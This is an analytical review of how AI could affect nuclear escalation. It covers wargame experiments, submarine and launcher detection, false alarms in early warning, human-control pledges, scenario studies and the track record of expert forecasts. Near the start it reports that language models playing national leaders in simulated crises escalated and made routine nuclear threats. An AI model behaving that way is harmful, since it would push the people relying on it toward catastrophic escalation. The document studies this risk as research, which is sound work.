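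But ranking radar stations is very different from advising a president on whether to fire on China. In Payne's games, the model also acted as the leader, with no general to question it and no instruction to present a range of views. A model asked for five options, including two that reduce the danger, might do well. All three of Payne's models have newer successors, which may behave better or worse, and an army could give any of them different instructions from those in the game.

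### From machine advice to escalation

The experiments test whether people follow advice, and the simulations show what models do when left to decide. The scenario requires both a model that recommends a dangerous step and leaders who take it. Together, the results give some idea of the risk, but they should not be treated as a forecast.

West Point cadets followed wrong advice an estimated 8.3 percent of the time. If an officer with the same error rate received ten pieces of bad advice during a crisis, and each decision were independent, the chance of following at least one would be about 58 percent. Real officers would become suspicious after the first few errors, which would lower the figure, or grow tired, which would raise it.

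An AI system that finds many more targets can also lead to many more strikes, even when officers distrust it. Shereshevsky considers this a more profound risk than automation bias, although the argument is theoretical. The laws of war permit armies to attack many targets that they need not attack, and in the past armies left many of these alone because they could not find them all. Shereshevsky imagines a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day. If officers approved 80 percent of the human list, they would order 80 strikes. If they distrusted the AI system and approved only 40 percent of its list, they would order 7,300 strikes in a year, assuming they had the weapons. The war would be far more destructive despite the officers' strong algorithm aversion, and they would not necessarily have broken any law.

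Against China or Russia, a target list proposed by software could include sites that matter to nuclear forces, and the number of strikes might look like an attempt to destroy the state, even if each recommendation were sound on its own. The rival's leaders would judge the attack by the pattern of explosions and would have no way of knowing that officers had rejected most of the software's proposals.

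The better-supported danger is therefore that careful people handling too many recommendations under a deadline will let a few bad ones through. There is little evidence that soldiers will approve whatever a machine suggests. Whether letting bad recommendations through would widen a great-power war remains untested, because none of these studies put experienced leaders in a crisis with a current model as their adviser and a human opponent.

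Such an experiment is feasible. Researchers could give half the teams an AI model and the other half a human staff, plant the same errors in both sets of advice, and vary the deadline. But detecting a rise from 25 to 45 percent in the share of teams that escalate would take about 90 teams with each kind of adviser. At four people per team, that is more than 700 players, not counting opponents, and few officials have experience of a nuclear crisis.

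## Technical assessments of AI and nuclear retaliation

Leaders in a nuclear crisis can wait for better information if they are sure that enough of their weapons would survive an attack. A government with this secure second-strike capability gains little by firing first, and its rival gains little by attacking it, because the government would still be able to retaliate. A government without it has a reason to fire early, even if it wants peace.

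To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to find nearly all of the rival's hidden missiles at once, destroy them before they moved or fired, and shoot down the rest. Missiles in fixed silos are easier targets because their positions are known. In the RAND study *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, Geist and Lohn (2018) explain that accurate weapons made silos vulnerable long ago, which is why nuclear powers turned to submarines and truck-mounted missiles.

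### Why partial success is not enough

Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 90 percent chance of finding and destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker has about a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) of destroying all ten, so at least one submarine survives about two times in three. An American Ohio-class submarine carries up to 20 missiles, and with four warheads on each it could hit 80 targets. To have a 90 percent chance of destroying all ten submarines, the attacker would need about a 99 percent chance against each.

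Independence is a doubtful assumption if the attacker relies on one new sensor, because the sensor's performance affects the chances of finding every submarine. In the extreme case, the sensor has a 90 percent chance of exposing every submarine and a 10 percent chance of exposing none. Each submarine still faces a 90 percent chance of destruction, but the chance of losing all ten rises from 35 percent to 90 percent. If the sensor fails, all ten survive and the attacker suffers full retaliation. A navy could test such a sensor by quietly following submarines in peacetime, but it could not test it against decoys and tactics that the rival was saving for a war.

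Missile defence would have to stop the missiles that survived a first strike. If one submarine fires 80 warheads and the defence stops each with probability 0.9, eight get through on average, and the chance of stopping them all is about one in 4,600. The United States has 44 ground-based interceptors for long-range missiles, fewer than the warheads on that one submarine. These interceptors hit warheads in space, where a light decoy follows the same path as a real warhead. AI might help to tell the two apart, but no public test has shown it doing so against a great power's best decoys.

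Destroying missiles while their engines are still burning avoids the decoys but requires interceptors in orbit. Only a few satellites are within reach of a launch site at any moment, and software cannot change that. In 2025 a panel of the American Physical Society estimated that countering ten solid-fuel missiles fired together would take about 16,000 orbiting interceptors. A defence that doesn't work can still affect a rival's plans. Geist and Lohn cite missile defence as a technology that upset the arms race without being viable.

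### Finding submarines

Seawater absorbs light and radio waves within a short distance, so navies hunt submarines mainly by sound. AI could pick a faint engine out of the noise of whales and merchant ships, suggest where to search and react faster when a contact appears. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, describes an American research programme, Task Force Ocean, that set out to collect ocean data and train software to track submarines better than people can. Sensors laid across narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could also detect submarines leaving on patrol.

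The article nevertheless argues that the oceans are unlikely to become transparent. Underwater drones would have to stay quiet and keep working for long periods on small batteries. They cannot easily send a position to headquarters from below the surface. Even watching the passages that Chinese submarines must use would take so many sensors that batteries and miniature electronics would have to improve along with AI.

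Magnetic sensors might avoid the limits of acoustic detection by picking up the slight disturbance that a submarine's steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field. The disturbance shrinks with the cube of distance, so a sensor 1,000 times more sensitive can detect a submarine only ten times further away. Even so, increasing the range from 1 kilometre to 10 would cut the number of sensors needed to cover ten million square kilometres of ocean from about 3 million to about 32,000. A country that plans to buy hundreds of thousands of drones could consider deploying 32,000 sensors, though it would also have to power them, protect them and receive their data within minutes.

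Superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance, make exceptionally sensitive magnetic detectors but need extreme cold. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, write that AI is beginning to help in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make the detectors easier to use at sea. They report no confirmed breakthrough.

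It also asks what would happen if AI made undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had made its first patrol, the science would have made a century's worth of progress. It would have reached the level planners had expected in 2130, fifty years after the end of that submarine's life. If AI only tripled the pace, the science of 2040 would match what planners had expected in 2060, well within the submarine's life.

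OpenAI, which published the paper, has a business that depends on people believing that AI will speed up science. Pruet and colleagues offer the tenfold figure as an illustration rather than a forecast, and they quote sceptics who think AI might slow science down by keeping flawed theories in use. Progress in sensing also depends on building instruments and testing them at sea, which takes months however quickly AI can analyse the results. The same research could also make submarines quieter or decoys better. The example is most useful as a warning about timing, because a government commits to a submarine for more than forty years, while a new detector might take ten years or less to develop.

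### Hitting mobile launchers

Truck-mounted missile launchers are easier to see than submarines but harder to hit than buildings. A truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 6.7 kilometres of its last known position after ten minutes, and within 20 kilometres after half an hour. The search area after half an hour is nine times as large as after ten minutes, although roads and terrain limit where the truck can go.

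Geist and Lohn used a RAND model that included the limits of sensors, image processing and weapons. They estimated that an attacker would need three 475-kiloton warheads with a ten-minute flight time, or five 100-kiloton warheads, to destroy even a launcher that satellites had just located. Destroying a hundred launchers would therefore take 300 of the larger warheads, most of the American stock of that type. An attacker using accurate nuclear cruise missiles launched from nearby would need only one or two per target. Conventional weapons might be enough if their flight took just a few minutes.

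Conventional weapons are the more worrying possibility because a threat to use them is easier to believe. But the aircraft or missile batteries would have to be very close to the launchers, and in China's interior that means flying deep into defended airspace. The opportunity to strike would last minutes, which would pressure the attacker to strike quickly and the defender to fire first. Geist and Lohn suggest an agreement to keep such weapons a certain distance from the launchers. Inspectors could check this distance much more easily than a rival's software.

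Hidden mobile launchers have been hard to destroy in combat. In 1991 American and allied aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks, and a US Air Force survey could not confirm that they had destroyed any. American drones in 2026 had far better software, yet AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary, describes a long contest in which Iranian crews tried to fire hidden missiles before loitering drones found them. Iran was still attacking in November. Its losses may have been heavy, but a nuclear deterrent needs only a few surviving launchers. If an attacker had a 95 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, five would survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all would be less than 1 percent.

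Defenders can also interfere with the search itself. At the 2017 RAND workshops on which the 2018 study is based, experts suggested disabling the sensors and communications that feed the AI. A defender could also disguise launchers with patterns that make image-recognition software misclassify them. One workshop group, mostly nuclear specialists, thought AI could track a rival's launchers. Another, which included a leading expert on generating fake images, thought such tricks would defeat it. Image recognition has improved greatly since then, but making it resistant to deliberate deception remains difficult, according to the AI Frontiers commentary.

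*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* adds that an attacker who locates the launchers must still track all of them at once across a large country, send their positions to its weapons and hit them before they move. It concludes that so much could go wrong that an attacker would probably hesitate. The argument is sound for today's forces. Its weakest point is the assumption that sensors, batteries and weapons will improve slowly, which Pruet and colleagues question.

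### When belief is enough

Geist and Lohn argue that a tracking system can be dangerous if a rival merely believes it works, and that one which almost works might be worse than one which does. A simple calculation shows how belief could matter. A leader who receives a warning can fire at once or wait. Let *q* be the chance that the attack is real and *v* the chance that, if it is, waiting would cost the country its ability to retaliate. If the leader considers starting a nuclear war by mistake exactly as bad as failing to answer a real attack, firing looks better when

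*qv* > 1 − *q*, or *q* > 1/(1 + *v*).

The leader must be 91 percent sure of the attack before firing if *v* is 0.1, but only 53 percent sure if *v* is 0.9. Only the leader's estimate of *v* affects the decision, so a claim about a new sensor could have the same effect as the sensor itself if the leader believed it. But a leader who thought firing by mistake was ten times worse would still want to be 92 percent sure with *v* at 0.9. The danger of believing *v* is high therefore depends heavily on how much leaders fear firing by mistake.

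*Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, warns that a state that feels vulnerable may respond by diversifying its arsenal or preparing to launch on warning, before any enemy warhead has landed. Russia has done some of this. Geist and Lohn report that Russian leaders lost confidence in mobile missiles and returned to large missiles in silos, which they would have to fire during an attack because the silos would not survive it. Russia also revealed a nuclear-powered underwater drone, now called Poseidon, that is meant to steer itself past American defences and destroy a coastal city.

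These decisions are good evidence that perceived vulnerability changes nuclear forces, but weaker evidence about AI, because Russia had worried about American missile defences and precision weapons for years. A government that feels vulnerable can also respond more safely, by building quieter submarines or better decoys.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* predicts that states confident in their second-strike forces will be slow to automate anything nuclear, because they have little to gain and much to lose, while insecure states will take more risks with automation. Outsiders can check this prediction over time. So far it fits the United States, where officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear tasks, and Russia, which has pursued Poseidon. Two cases don't prove the prediction, and the article names North Korea and Pakistan as other states that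 might be tempted to take such risks.

### Early warning and command

AI could cause a nuclear crisis by producing a false warning of attack, even if it never helps anyone find a submarine. On September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite system called Oko reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, and ground radar showed nothing, so he reported a malfunction. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket engines. Oko did not use machine learning, but modern image-recognition software could make a similar mistake when conditions are missing from its training data.

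The lack of real training data is a serious problem for AI in early warning. No country has ever recorded a large nuclear attack, so developers have to train the software on simulations. A rival could feed the system false signals, or could believe that the system would classify a certain pattern of launches as harmless. Geist and Lohn worry that such a belief might encourage a first strike even if it was wrong.

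Better software should also reduce false alarms and give leaders more time, but it would make the remaining false alarms more convincing. Suppose a system catches every real attack and gives a false alarm on one night in 1,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary night is one in 100,000, an alarm has only a 1 percent chance of being real. In a crisis that raises the chance of attack to one in 1,000, an alarm is as likely to be real as false. If AI then cuts false alarms to one night in 10,000, an alarm during the crisis is 91 percent likely to be real. The frightened leader with *v* at 0.9, who needed to be 53 percent sure, would not launch under the old system but would under the new one. These figures are invented, but they show why an army should not assume that a more accurate system is safer without asking what leaders will do when it is wrong. An independent check, such as Petrov's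 ground radar, becomes more important as the first system improves.

The Soviet Union came closer than any other state to automating retaliation. It reportedly considered a system nicknamed Dead Hand that would have fired its surviving missiles automatically if the system lost contact with the leadership. It instead chose a version called Perimeter, which by most accounts would pass launch authority to officers in the field. Russian media reports suggest that Perimeter still exists and uses some kind of AI, though they don't reveal what the AI does.

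Command systems are also vulnerable to hackers. Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* points out that adding AI gives hackers more ways in and lets them corrupt the software's training data. The Pentagon plans to connect its nuclear and conventional command systems more closely, so a hacker trying to slow an American air campaign might appear to be attacking the nuclear forces. Keeping some nuclear communications entirely separate would reduce that risk, but it would require maintaining two systems.

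More routine uses of AI in nuclear forces seem much safer. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) lists planning and predictive maintenance, and suggests that AI could even strengthen human oversight. It recommends that governments limit their own use of AI where the risk is catastrophic, partly because an international agreement would be hard to verify.

### Pledges of human control

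In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired American general who once led the Pentagon's work on AI, presents the statement as evidence of a growing consensus.

The Biden-Xi consensus covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two months earlier, at a summit in Seoul, about 60 countries had endorsed human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) reported that China attended but did not sign. If a president ordered a launch after a software warning of 200 incoming missiles, the order would satisfy the Biden-Xi statement, but the Seoul text would also require human control over the warning.

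The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, reports that the Trump administration kept the broader American wording in a May 2026 report, which promised a human "in the loop" in all cases for informing and executing the president's decisions. It also reports that China's November 2025 arms control white paper called for weapons to remain under human control and for people to bear ultimate responsibility.

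Russia has no such joint statement with the United States. In its 2026 report, it said that human judgement plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces, under strict oversight by its top leaders. It accepts human control of AI weapons in general as an important limit, but opposes putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define them. Its objection to vague terms is reasonable, but refusing every proposed definition also leaves Russia free to act as it chooses.

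The United States and China were slow to build on the 2024 statement. In May, CNAS (2026) reported that AI had come up briefly when Trump and Xi met in October 2025, but that no further talks had followed. In September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

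Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to involve humans in any military decision that uses AI (Reuters, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He also gave a weaker version, in which the rule covers only "major" operations. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. The agreement seems broader than the 2024 statement and even less precise.

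A rival learns little from any of these pledges, because no leader wants to give up control of nuclear weapons anyway. It would learn more from a pledge that constrained behaviour. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* proposes technical talks on automatic "firebreaks" to stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation, and a move away from plans for prompt retaliation. Moving away from prompt retaliation would do more to address false alarms, because a leader who does not plan to fire within minutes has time to check whether the missiles exist.

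### Will people take more risks?

The AI Frontiers commentary argues that no government will let AI decide on nuclear war, and that fear of this distracts from more likely dangers. AI has no nuclear wars to learn from and remains easy to deceive. Elected leaders would face a public outcry for letting AI decide, and authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. In China, only Xi, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, can order a launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the Chinese armed forces found none for nuclear decisions, but this is weak evidence because requests for nuclear software are the most likely to be secret.

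The commentary instead warns about how people will act. If leaders think only one side can win an arms race, they will see every technical advance as a catastrophe. Deception and overconfidence make it harder to judge a rival, and faster weapons leave less time to think. Its main example of a faster weapon is the hypersonic glider, which manoeuvres on its way to the target. It estimates that these gliders could cut decision time from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to under ten. This probably overstates the change for the United States, whose infrared satellites can detect the launch itself, although the target may remain uncertain for longer.

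This view partly overlaps with Geist and Lohn's, because both locate the danger in what people believe. The commentary focuses mostly on leaders who overestimate their own AI or underestimate a rival's, while Geist and Lohn give more weight to leaders who fear for their retaliatory forces. One government's optimism can cause the other's fear, so the two could easily occur together. The commentary is less convincing when it dismisses the idea that a leader would consult AI on a nuclear strike. Even a president who never consults a chatbot could receive a briefing that AI software has sorted and summarised. Nuclear threats were routine in the wargames between language models, which is a reason to test such software no matter who orders a strike.

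### The stability-instability paradox

Secure retaliation may make smaller wars more likely. In 1961 the political scientist Glenn Snyder argued that the more confident two states are that neither will start an all-out nuclear war, the freer they may feel to fight on a smaller scale, an idea known as the stability-instability paradox. India and Pakistan fought a limited war at Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons.

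Johnson (2024), in *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare*, contrasts two readings of the paradox. In the "red-line" model, fear of nuclear war reliably limits how far smaller conflicts escalate, so provoking a rival is fairly safe. In the "brinkmanship" model, states provoke each other because the fight might get out of control, and each hopes the other will back down first, so every provocation carries some risk of nuclear war. Johnson favours the second model and argues that AI raises this risk by leaving less time for deliberation and introducing new kinds of error. He illustrates the argument with two fictional wars over Taiwan in 2030.

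In the first scenario, the United States and China have both rushed AI advisory systems into service before they finished testing them. At 6:30 a.m., a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an uncrewed Chinese vessel and sinks it. False reports and cyberattacks spread, and China's mobile missiles begin to move. The American system recommends a show of force, so the White House sends a bomber over the Taiwan Strait at 7:25. China's system classifies a rise in American communications as a sign of an attack and recommends striking first with conventional weapons. Chinese leaders agree at 7:50. Five minutes later, the American system recommends a limited nuclear response. Millions die, and nobody can fully reconstruct why the two systems gave the advice they did.

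People approve each decisive step in this story, so the leaders could claim to have kept the Biden-Xi promise, but they have too little time to use their control well. A required wait of, say, six hours between an adviser's recommendation and any resulting attack would have interrupted the story, but a government that expected its forces to be destroyed sooner would not obey the rule.

The second war begins with a Chinese invasion. A swarm of Chinese drones loses contact with its controllers and attacks an American aircraft carrier on its own. The United States responds with a conventional raid on the Yulin naval base on Hainan island, which houses China's missile submarines. The United States intends the raid as a limited response, but China sees it as an attempt to destroy its nuclear deterrent. China strikes American bases in Japan and Guam while detonating a nuclear weapon high above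 the sea near Hawaii to disable electronics and signal that the Americans should stop.

Johnson writes that his scenarios support the brinkmanship model, but they cannot test it because he chose every event. He acknowledges that such stories cannot be falsified and can look contrived. The first scenario assumes that both countries have connected strategic AI advisers to their nuclear command systems, which neither is known to have done. Any one long chain of events is also unlikely. If the first scenario needs six steps, each with an even chance, the whole sequence happens less than 2 percent of the time. Many other sequences are possible, however, and nobody can add up all their probabilities.

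The stories are more useful for finding points where the chain of events could be interrupted. In the second story, a standing American rule against bombing bases that house nuclear submarines would have prevented the most dangerous misreading, and the United States could adopt it without China's consent. But the rule would also give the Chinese attack submarines at Yulin a safe harbour from which to hunt American ships.

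## Forecasts, surveys and tabletop exercises by experts

Whether a rule against bombing the Yulin naval base would be worth its drawbacks depends on how likely a war over Taiwan is to turn nuclear. Combat records and experiments can't provide that probability, so governments ask experts to estimate it.

### What "likely" means

In March 1951 American intelligence agencies called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, whose office wrote the estimate, had odds of about 65 to 35 in mind. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what they meant by it, their answers ran from 20 percent to 80 percent. Intelligence services now tie such words to numbers. The British government's version is the probability yardstick:

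| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | up to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| Unlikely | about 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | about 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | about 55–75% |
| Highly likely | about 80–90% |
| Almost certain | about 95% or more |

"Likely" can refer to different probabilities in different documents. In the US Annual Threat Assessment it means 55 to 80 percent, while in *Future Dynamics of Warfare* (Bell, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), a study by five officers at the US Army War College, it means 56 to 70 percent. The officers judge it likely that drone swarms will disrupt enemy forces "more effectively" by 2035. This forecast will be hard to check, even with a percentage range, because people can disagree about what counts as more effective.

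Careful analysts also state their confidence separately from the probability they assign. A person who has tested a coin and a person who knows nothing about a border dispute may both answer 50 percent, but one more toss would hardly change the coin estimate, while one report from the border could completely change the other. The officer who wrote the drone forecast gave it medium confidence and admitted limited experience with the subject.

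### A risk divided into stages

Analysts often break a question that is too big to judge directly into smaller ones. In August 2026 Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, did this for the danger that a smaller war draws in the great powers. Their main formula, with simpler symbols, is

*P* = *W* × *I* × *E* × (1 − *D*).

*W* is the rate at which smaller wars occur, *I* the chance that great powers get involved on opposing sides, *E* the chance that their involvement creates pressure to escalate, and *D* the chance that leaders defuse that pressure. They describe *P* as the probability of a great-power war given a smaller one. But a probability that already assumes a smaller war should not include *W*, so the product makes more sense as the total risk from this route.

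Another formula covers smaller wars that never spread but worsen relations between the great powers. It multiplies the usual rate of great-power crises by the chance that a crisis becomes a war and by a factor for the effect of smaller wars, where 1 means no effect.

Kempkey and colleagues examine three ways smaller wars could affect the risk of great-power war. First, they think it "somewhat likely" that proxy wars, in which great powers support opposing sides, will become more dangerous as AI makes involvement cheaper, shortens the time for decisions and spreads false reports. They name the South China Sea, India and Pakistan, and Sudan as places to watch. Second, smaller wars may damage trust between the great powers. There were 61 active conflicts involving states in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. Third, these wars can serve as weapons tests. They are nearly certain that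 this speeds up military AI, but they call its effect on the risk of great-power war "genuinely open", partly because the fighting in Ukraine seems to favour defenders.

The main weakness of these judgements is that they give little indication of the size of the changes they predict. Kempkey and colleagues state that "likely" refers to the direction of a change, so a rise in the escalation rate from 2.0 to 2.1 percent would prove them right. They also say they use the British yardstick, but "somewhat likely", their usual phrase for great-power war, is not one of its terms and so has no numerical band.

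Putting numbers on each stage would create a different problem, because multiplying them compounds the uncertainty. If an analyst believes that each of the four factors lies between 0.2 and 0.5, the product could be anything from 0.0016 (0.2⁴) to 0.0625 (0.5⁴), a range of about 39 to 1. If the errors at the four stages were independent, they would partly cancel and the plausible range would shrink to roughly 6 to 1. However, an analyst who overrates AI will probably overrate it at every stage. Kempkey and colleagues recognise that the spread of AI affects several of their factors at once, but they do not try to correct for it.

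The result is most sensitive to *D*. If AI lowers the share of dangerous situations that leaders defuse from 99 percent to 98 percent, the risk of war doubles, but experts cannot detect so small a change by reading case studies.

Dozens of proxy wars during the Cold War led to no war between the United States and the Soviet Union, which is the obvious objection to the argument. Kempkey and colleagues reply that the risk was high but leaders managed it well, though sometimes only barely. American warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week. In a study of 58 cases in which a great power had committed to defending an ally, the commitment failed to prevent escalation about 41 percent of the time.

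A count of zero is also weaker evidence than it looks. If each of 50 proxy wars had a 1 percent chance of becoming a superpower war, there would still be about a 60 percent chance that none did. The count also depends on which countries are considered great powers. Kempkey and colleagues treat the Korean War as a close call, but American and Chinese troops fought each other there for more than two and a half years. If China is included, as it is in their present-day cases, the record is one in 50. China had no nuclear weapons then, which is a good reason not to apply that rate to a war today.

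### What experts expect

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, asked 357 strategists and forecasters in late 2024 about the coming decade. About 40 percent expected another world war by 2035, and 65 percent expected China to try to take Taiwan by force, up from 50 percent a year earlier. The first figure is a share of respondents, not a probability of war, though news reports can easily confuse the two. For example, if those who answered yes put the chance of war at 60 percent on average, and the others put it at 10 percent, the average estimate would be 30 percent. The 15-point rise in the Taiwan figure in a single year suggests that respondents were reacting to the news.

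Surveys that ask for probabilities produce less alarming answers. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published estimates of the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people by 2045. The median was 5 percent among 110 experts on nuclear risk and 1 percent among 41 experienced forecasters. The experts know more about nuclear weapons, but they may have chosen the field because nuclear risk already worried them. The forecasters have better records on questions that resolve within a year or two, but that may not make them much more accurate about 2045.

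Experts on Taiwan disagree more about what China could do than is apparent from the Atlantic Council's figures. In a CSIS survey from January 2024, only 27 percent of 52 American specialists and 17 percent of 35 Taiwanese specialists thought China could carry out an invasion effectively, but far more thought it could manage a blockade. Respondents who doubted that an invasion would succeed could still expect China to attempt one.

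AI's contribution is harder to find in such surveys. In 2021 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked 75 researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe and judge which scenario was responsible. One option was a war that AI had made more likely or worse. They disagreed considerably about which scenario was most likely, and many were unsure of their own answers. Even a clear answer would not have given the probability of such a war, because the question assumed that a catastrophe had happened.

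The wording of a question can also determine the answer. *Eroding Trust In Government* (2024), a CSIS study, drew on six exercises with more than 50 specialists and a survey of over 1,000 Americans. Both groups expected future hackers to attack government services, infrastructure and public trust. But the study was about cyber campaigns against the federal government, so it is unsurprising that the answers included government services.

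### Officials in a simulated crisis

In a tabletop exercise, officials receive a scenario and discuss what to do. Unlike the experimental wargames, most of these exercises have no control group and no rules for deciding which side wins. Girven reports that RAND's Infinite Potential series ran 52 sessions of nine scenarios in its first year, for more than 1,400 player hours. Each session lasts two hours, so sessions averaged about 13 players. According to RAND, players act as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president on national security.

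*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of one scenario. China announces a $200 billion programme to build AGI within twelve months, and an American company says it has already succeeded and wants Washington's help. Players who believed that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response. This fits Mueller's argument that leaders' beliefs about AI progress may matter more than actual progress. The players also had no reliable way to check the company's claim, and the need for one was among the main lessons.

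The series also includes a scenario called Cyber Surprise. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in which RAND's European branch used the same method with governments in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members facing a cyber crisis caused using AI. Using real policymakers is a great advantage over experiments on students, but a two-hour session is too short to reproduce the exhaustion and office politics of a crisis that lasts for weeks.

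*A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, by Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri, found through CSIS's games on destructive cyberattacks that American policymakers had no coherent framework for thinking about cyber conflict. The less sure players were that a government was behind the attack, the more slowly and tentatively they responded, and they were least sure in the game about Russia. One player said they had to "hurry up and wait". In every scenario, the debate centred on whether the country was at war, and the players could not agree.

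AI could make that disagreement more dangerous. If attacks unfold within hours but identifying the attacker takes weeks, leaders must either let the damage continue or retaliate on a guess. An attacker who knows this may expect to be able to do more without provoking retaliation, and may misjudge where the limit is.

On July 21, 2026, CSIS gave members of Congress and their staff a similar problem. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) describes simulated attacks on American infrastructure, including transport, during a crisis over Taiwan that began in the summer of 2027. CSIS's *Red Kraken* then used the exercise to argue for several bills, one of which could fund ports and transport authorities. The subsidies may be sensible, but the players included legislators who could vote on those bills, so the exercise was partly an effort to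 persuade them. A language-model agent played the Chinese government, so its moves are very weak evidence of what Beijing would do.

In October, Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that AI companies were rehearsing for the aftermath of a major attack involving AI. Lawson (2026) objects in *The Day After 2* that people in cyber policy have predicted such disasters for thirty years, and that journalists treat rehearsals by important people as evidence that a disaster will happen. By Lawson's account, the companies expect an attack within 6 to 12 months, probably one that shuts down banking, the internet, or even power and water. They will have been wrong if no such attack has happened by October 2027.

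Lawson is right that a scenario is not evidence, but thirty quiet years are reassuring only if whatever kept them quiet persists. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) agrees that cyber operations have mostly fallen short of expectations, but thinks the main reason was a shortage of expert hackers, which AI is already easing.

### How good the forecasts have been

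Philip Tetlock, an American psychologist, began testing political experts' forecasts in the 1980s. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that Tetlock was struck by how sharply respected analysts disagreed about where the Cold War was going. Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts over nearly two decades, and most did worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. In later tournaments, he found a small group who did much better. These "superforecasters" tended to start from how often similar events had happened and revise their estimates in small steps.

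Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions about AI and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the heads of AI companies tended to overestimate it, and only slightly. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, but AI did so in less than two years.

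Other reviews have judged forecasters more favorably. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged the predictions that 352 researchers made in 2016 to be about right. For 2025, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was close on most tests. The exception was a test of hacking skill, on which the forecasts were 20 percentage points too low. This error matters because hacking is the ability on the list most relevant to attacks on infrastructure.

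Forecasts about war have often been wrong. Leaders wrongly expected quick victories in 1914 and in Ukraine in 2022. In 1937 British planners feared that German bombers could kill 600,000 people in 60 days, but bombing killed about 60,000 British civilians in the entire Second World War. In a memo leaked in January 2023, the American general Mike Minihan told his officers, "My gut tells me we will fight in 2025", meaning against China, but the two countries did not go to war that year.

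The Polish banker Jan Bloch is a good example of a forecaster who correctly predicted how a war would be fought but misjudged whether it would happen. In 1898 he predicted that modern rifles and artillery would force armies into trenches, and that a war between great powers would drag on until it ruined their economies. He was right about nearly all of this, but he wrongly concluded that such a war had become practically impossible, because no sensible government would start one.

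Bloch's mistake is easy to repeat with AI. A forecast of AI capability extends a trend that has new data every month and that no opponent is trying to change. A forecast of war must also get right whether armed forces adopt the technology, whether the enemy finds a counter, and whether a few leaders decide to fight. In the earlier example, knowing one of the four factors exactly would still leave a range of about 16 to 1. It may not even be clear whether a new capability makes war more or less likely, since a better drone could tempt an attacker or help a defender to deter one. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output so far. A technology's effects can lag well behind its test scores, and this is probably true in armies too.

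Forecasters of great-power war also get almost no practice. Suppose one puts the annual risk at 1 percent and another at 5 percent. After ten peaceful years, the evidence would favour the lower estimate by only about 1.5 to 1. Reaching 20 to 1 would take about 73 years of peace. In 2005 Senator Richard Lugar's office surveyed 85 security experts, who on average gave a 29 percent chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. No attack occurred, but their average estimate had implied a 71 percent chance of that outcome.

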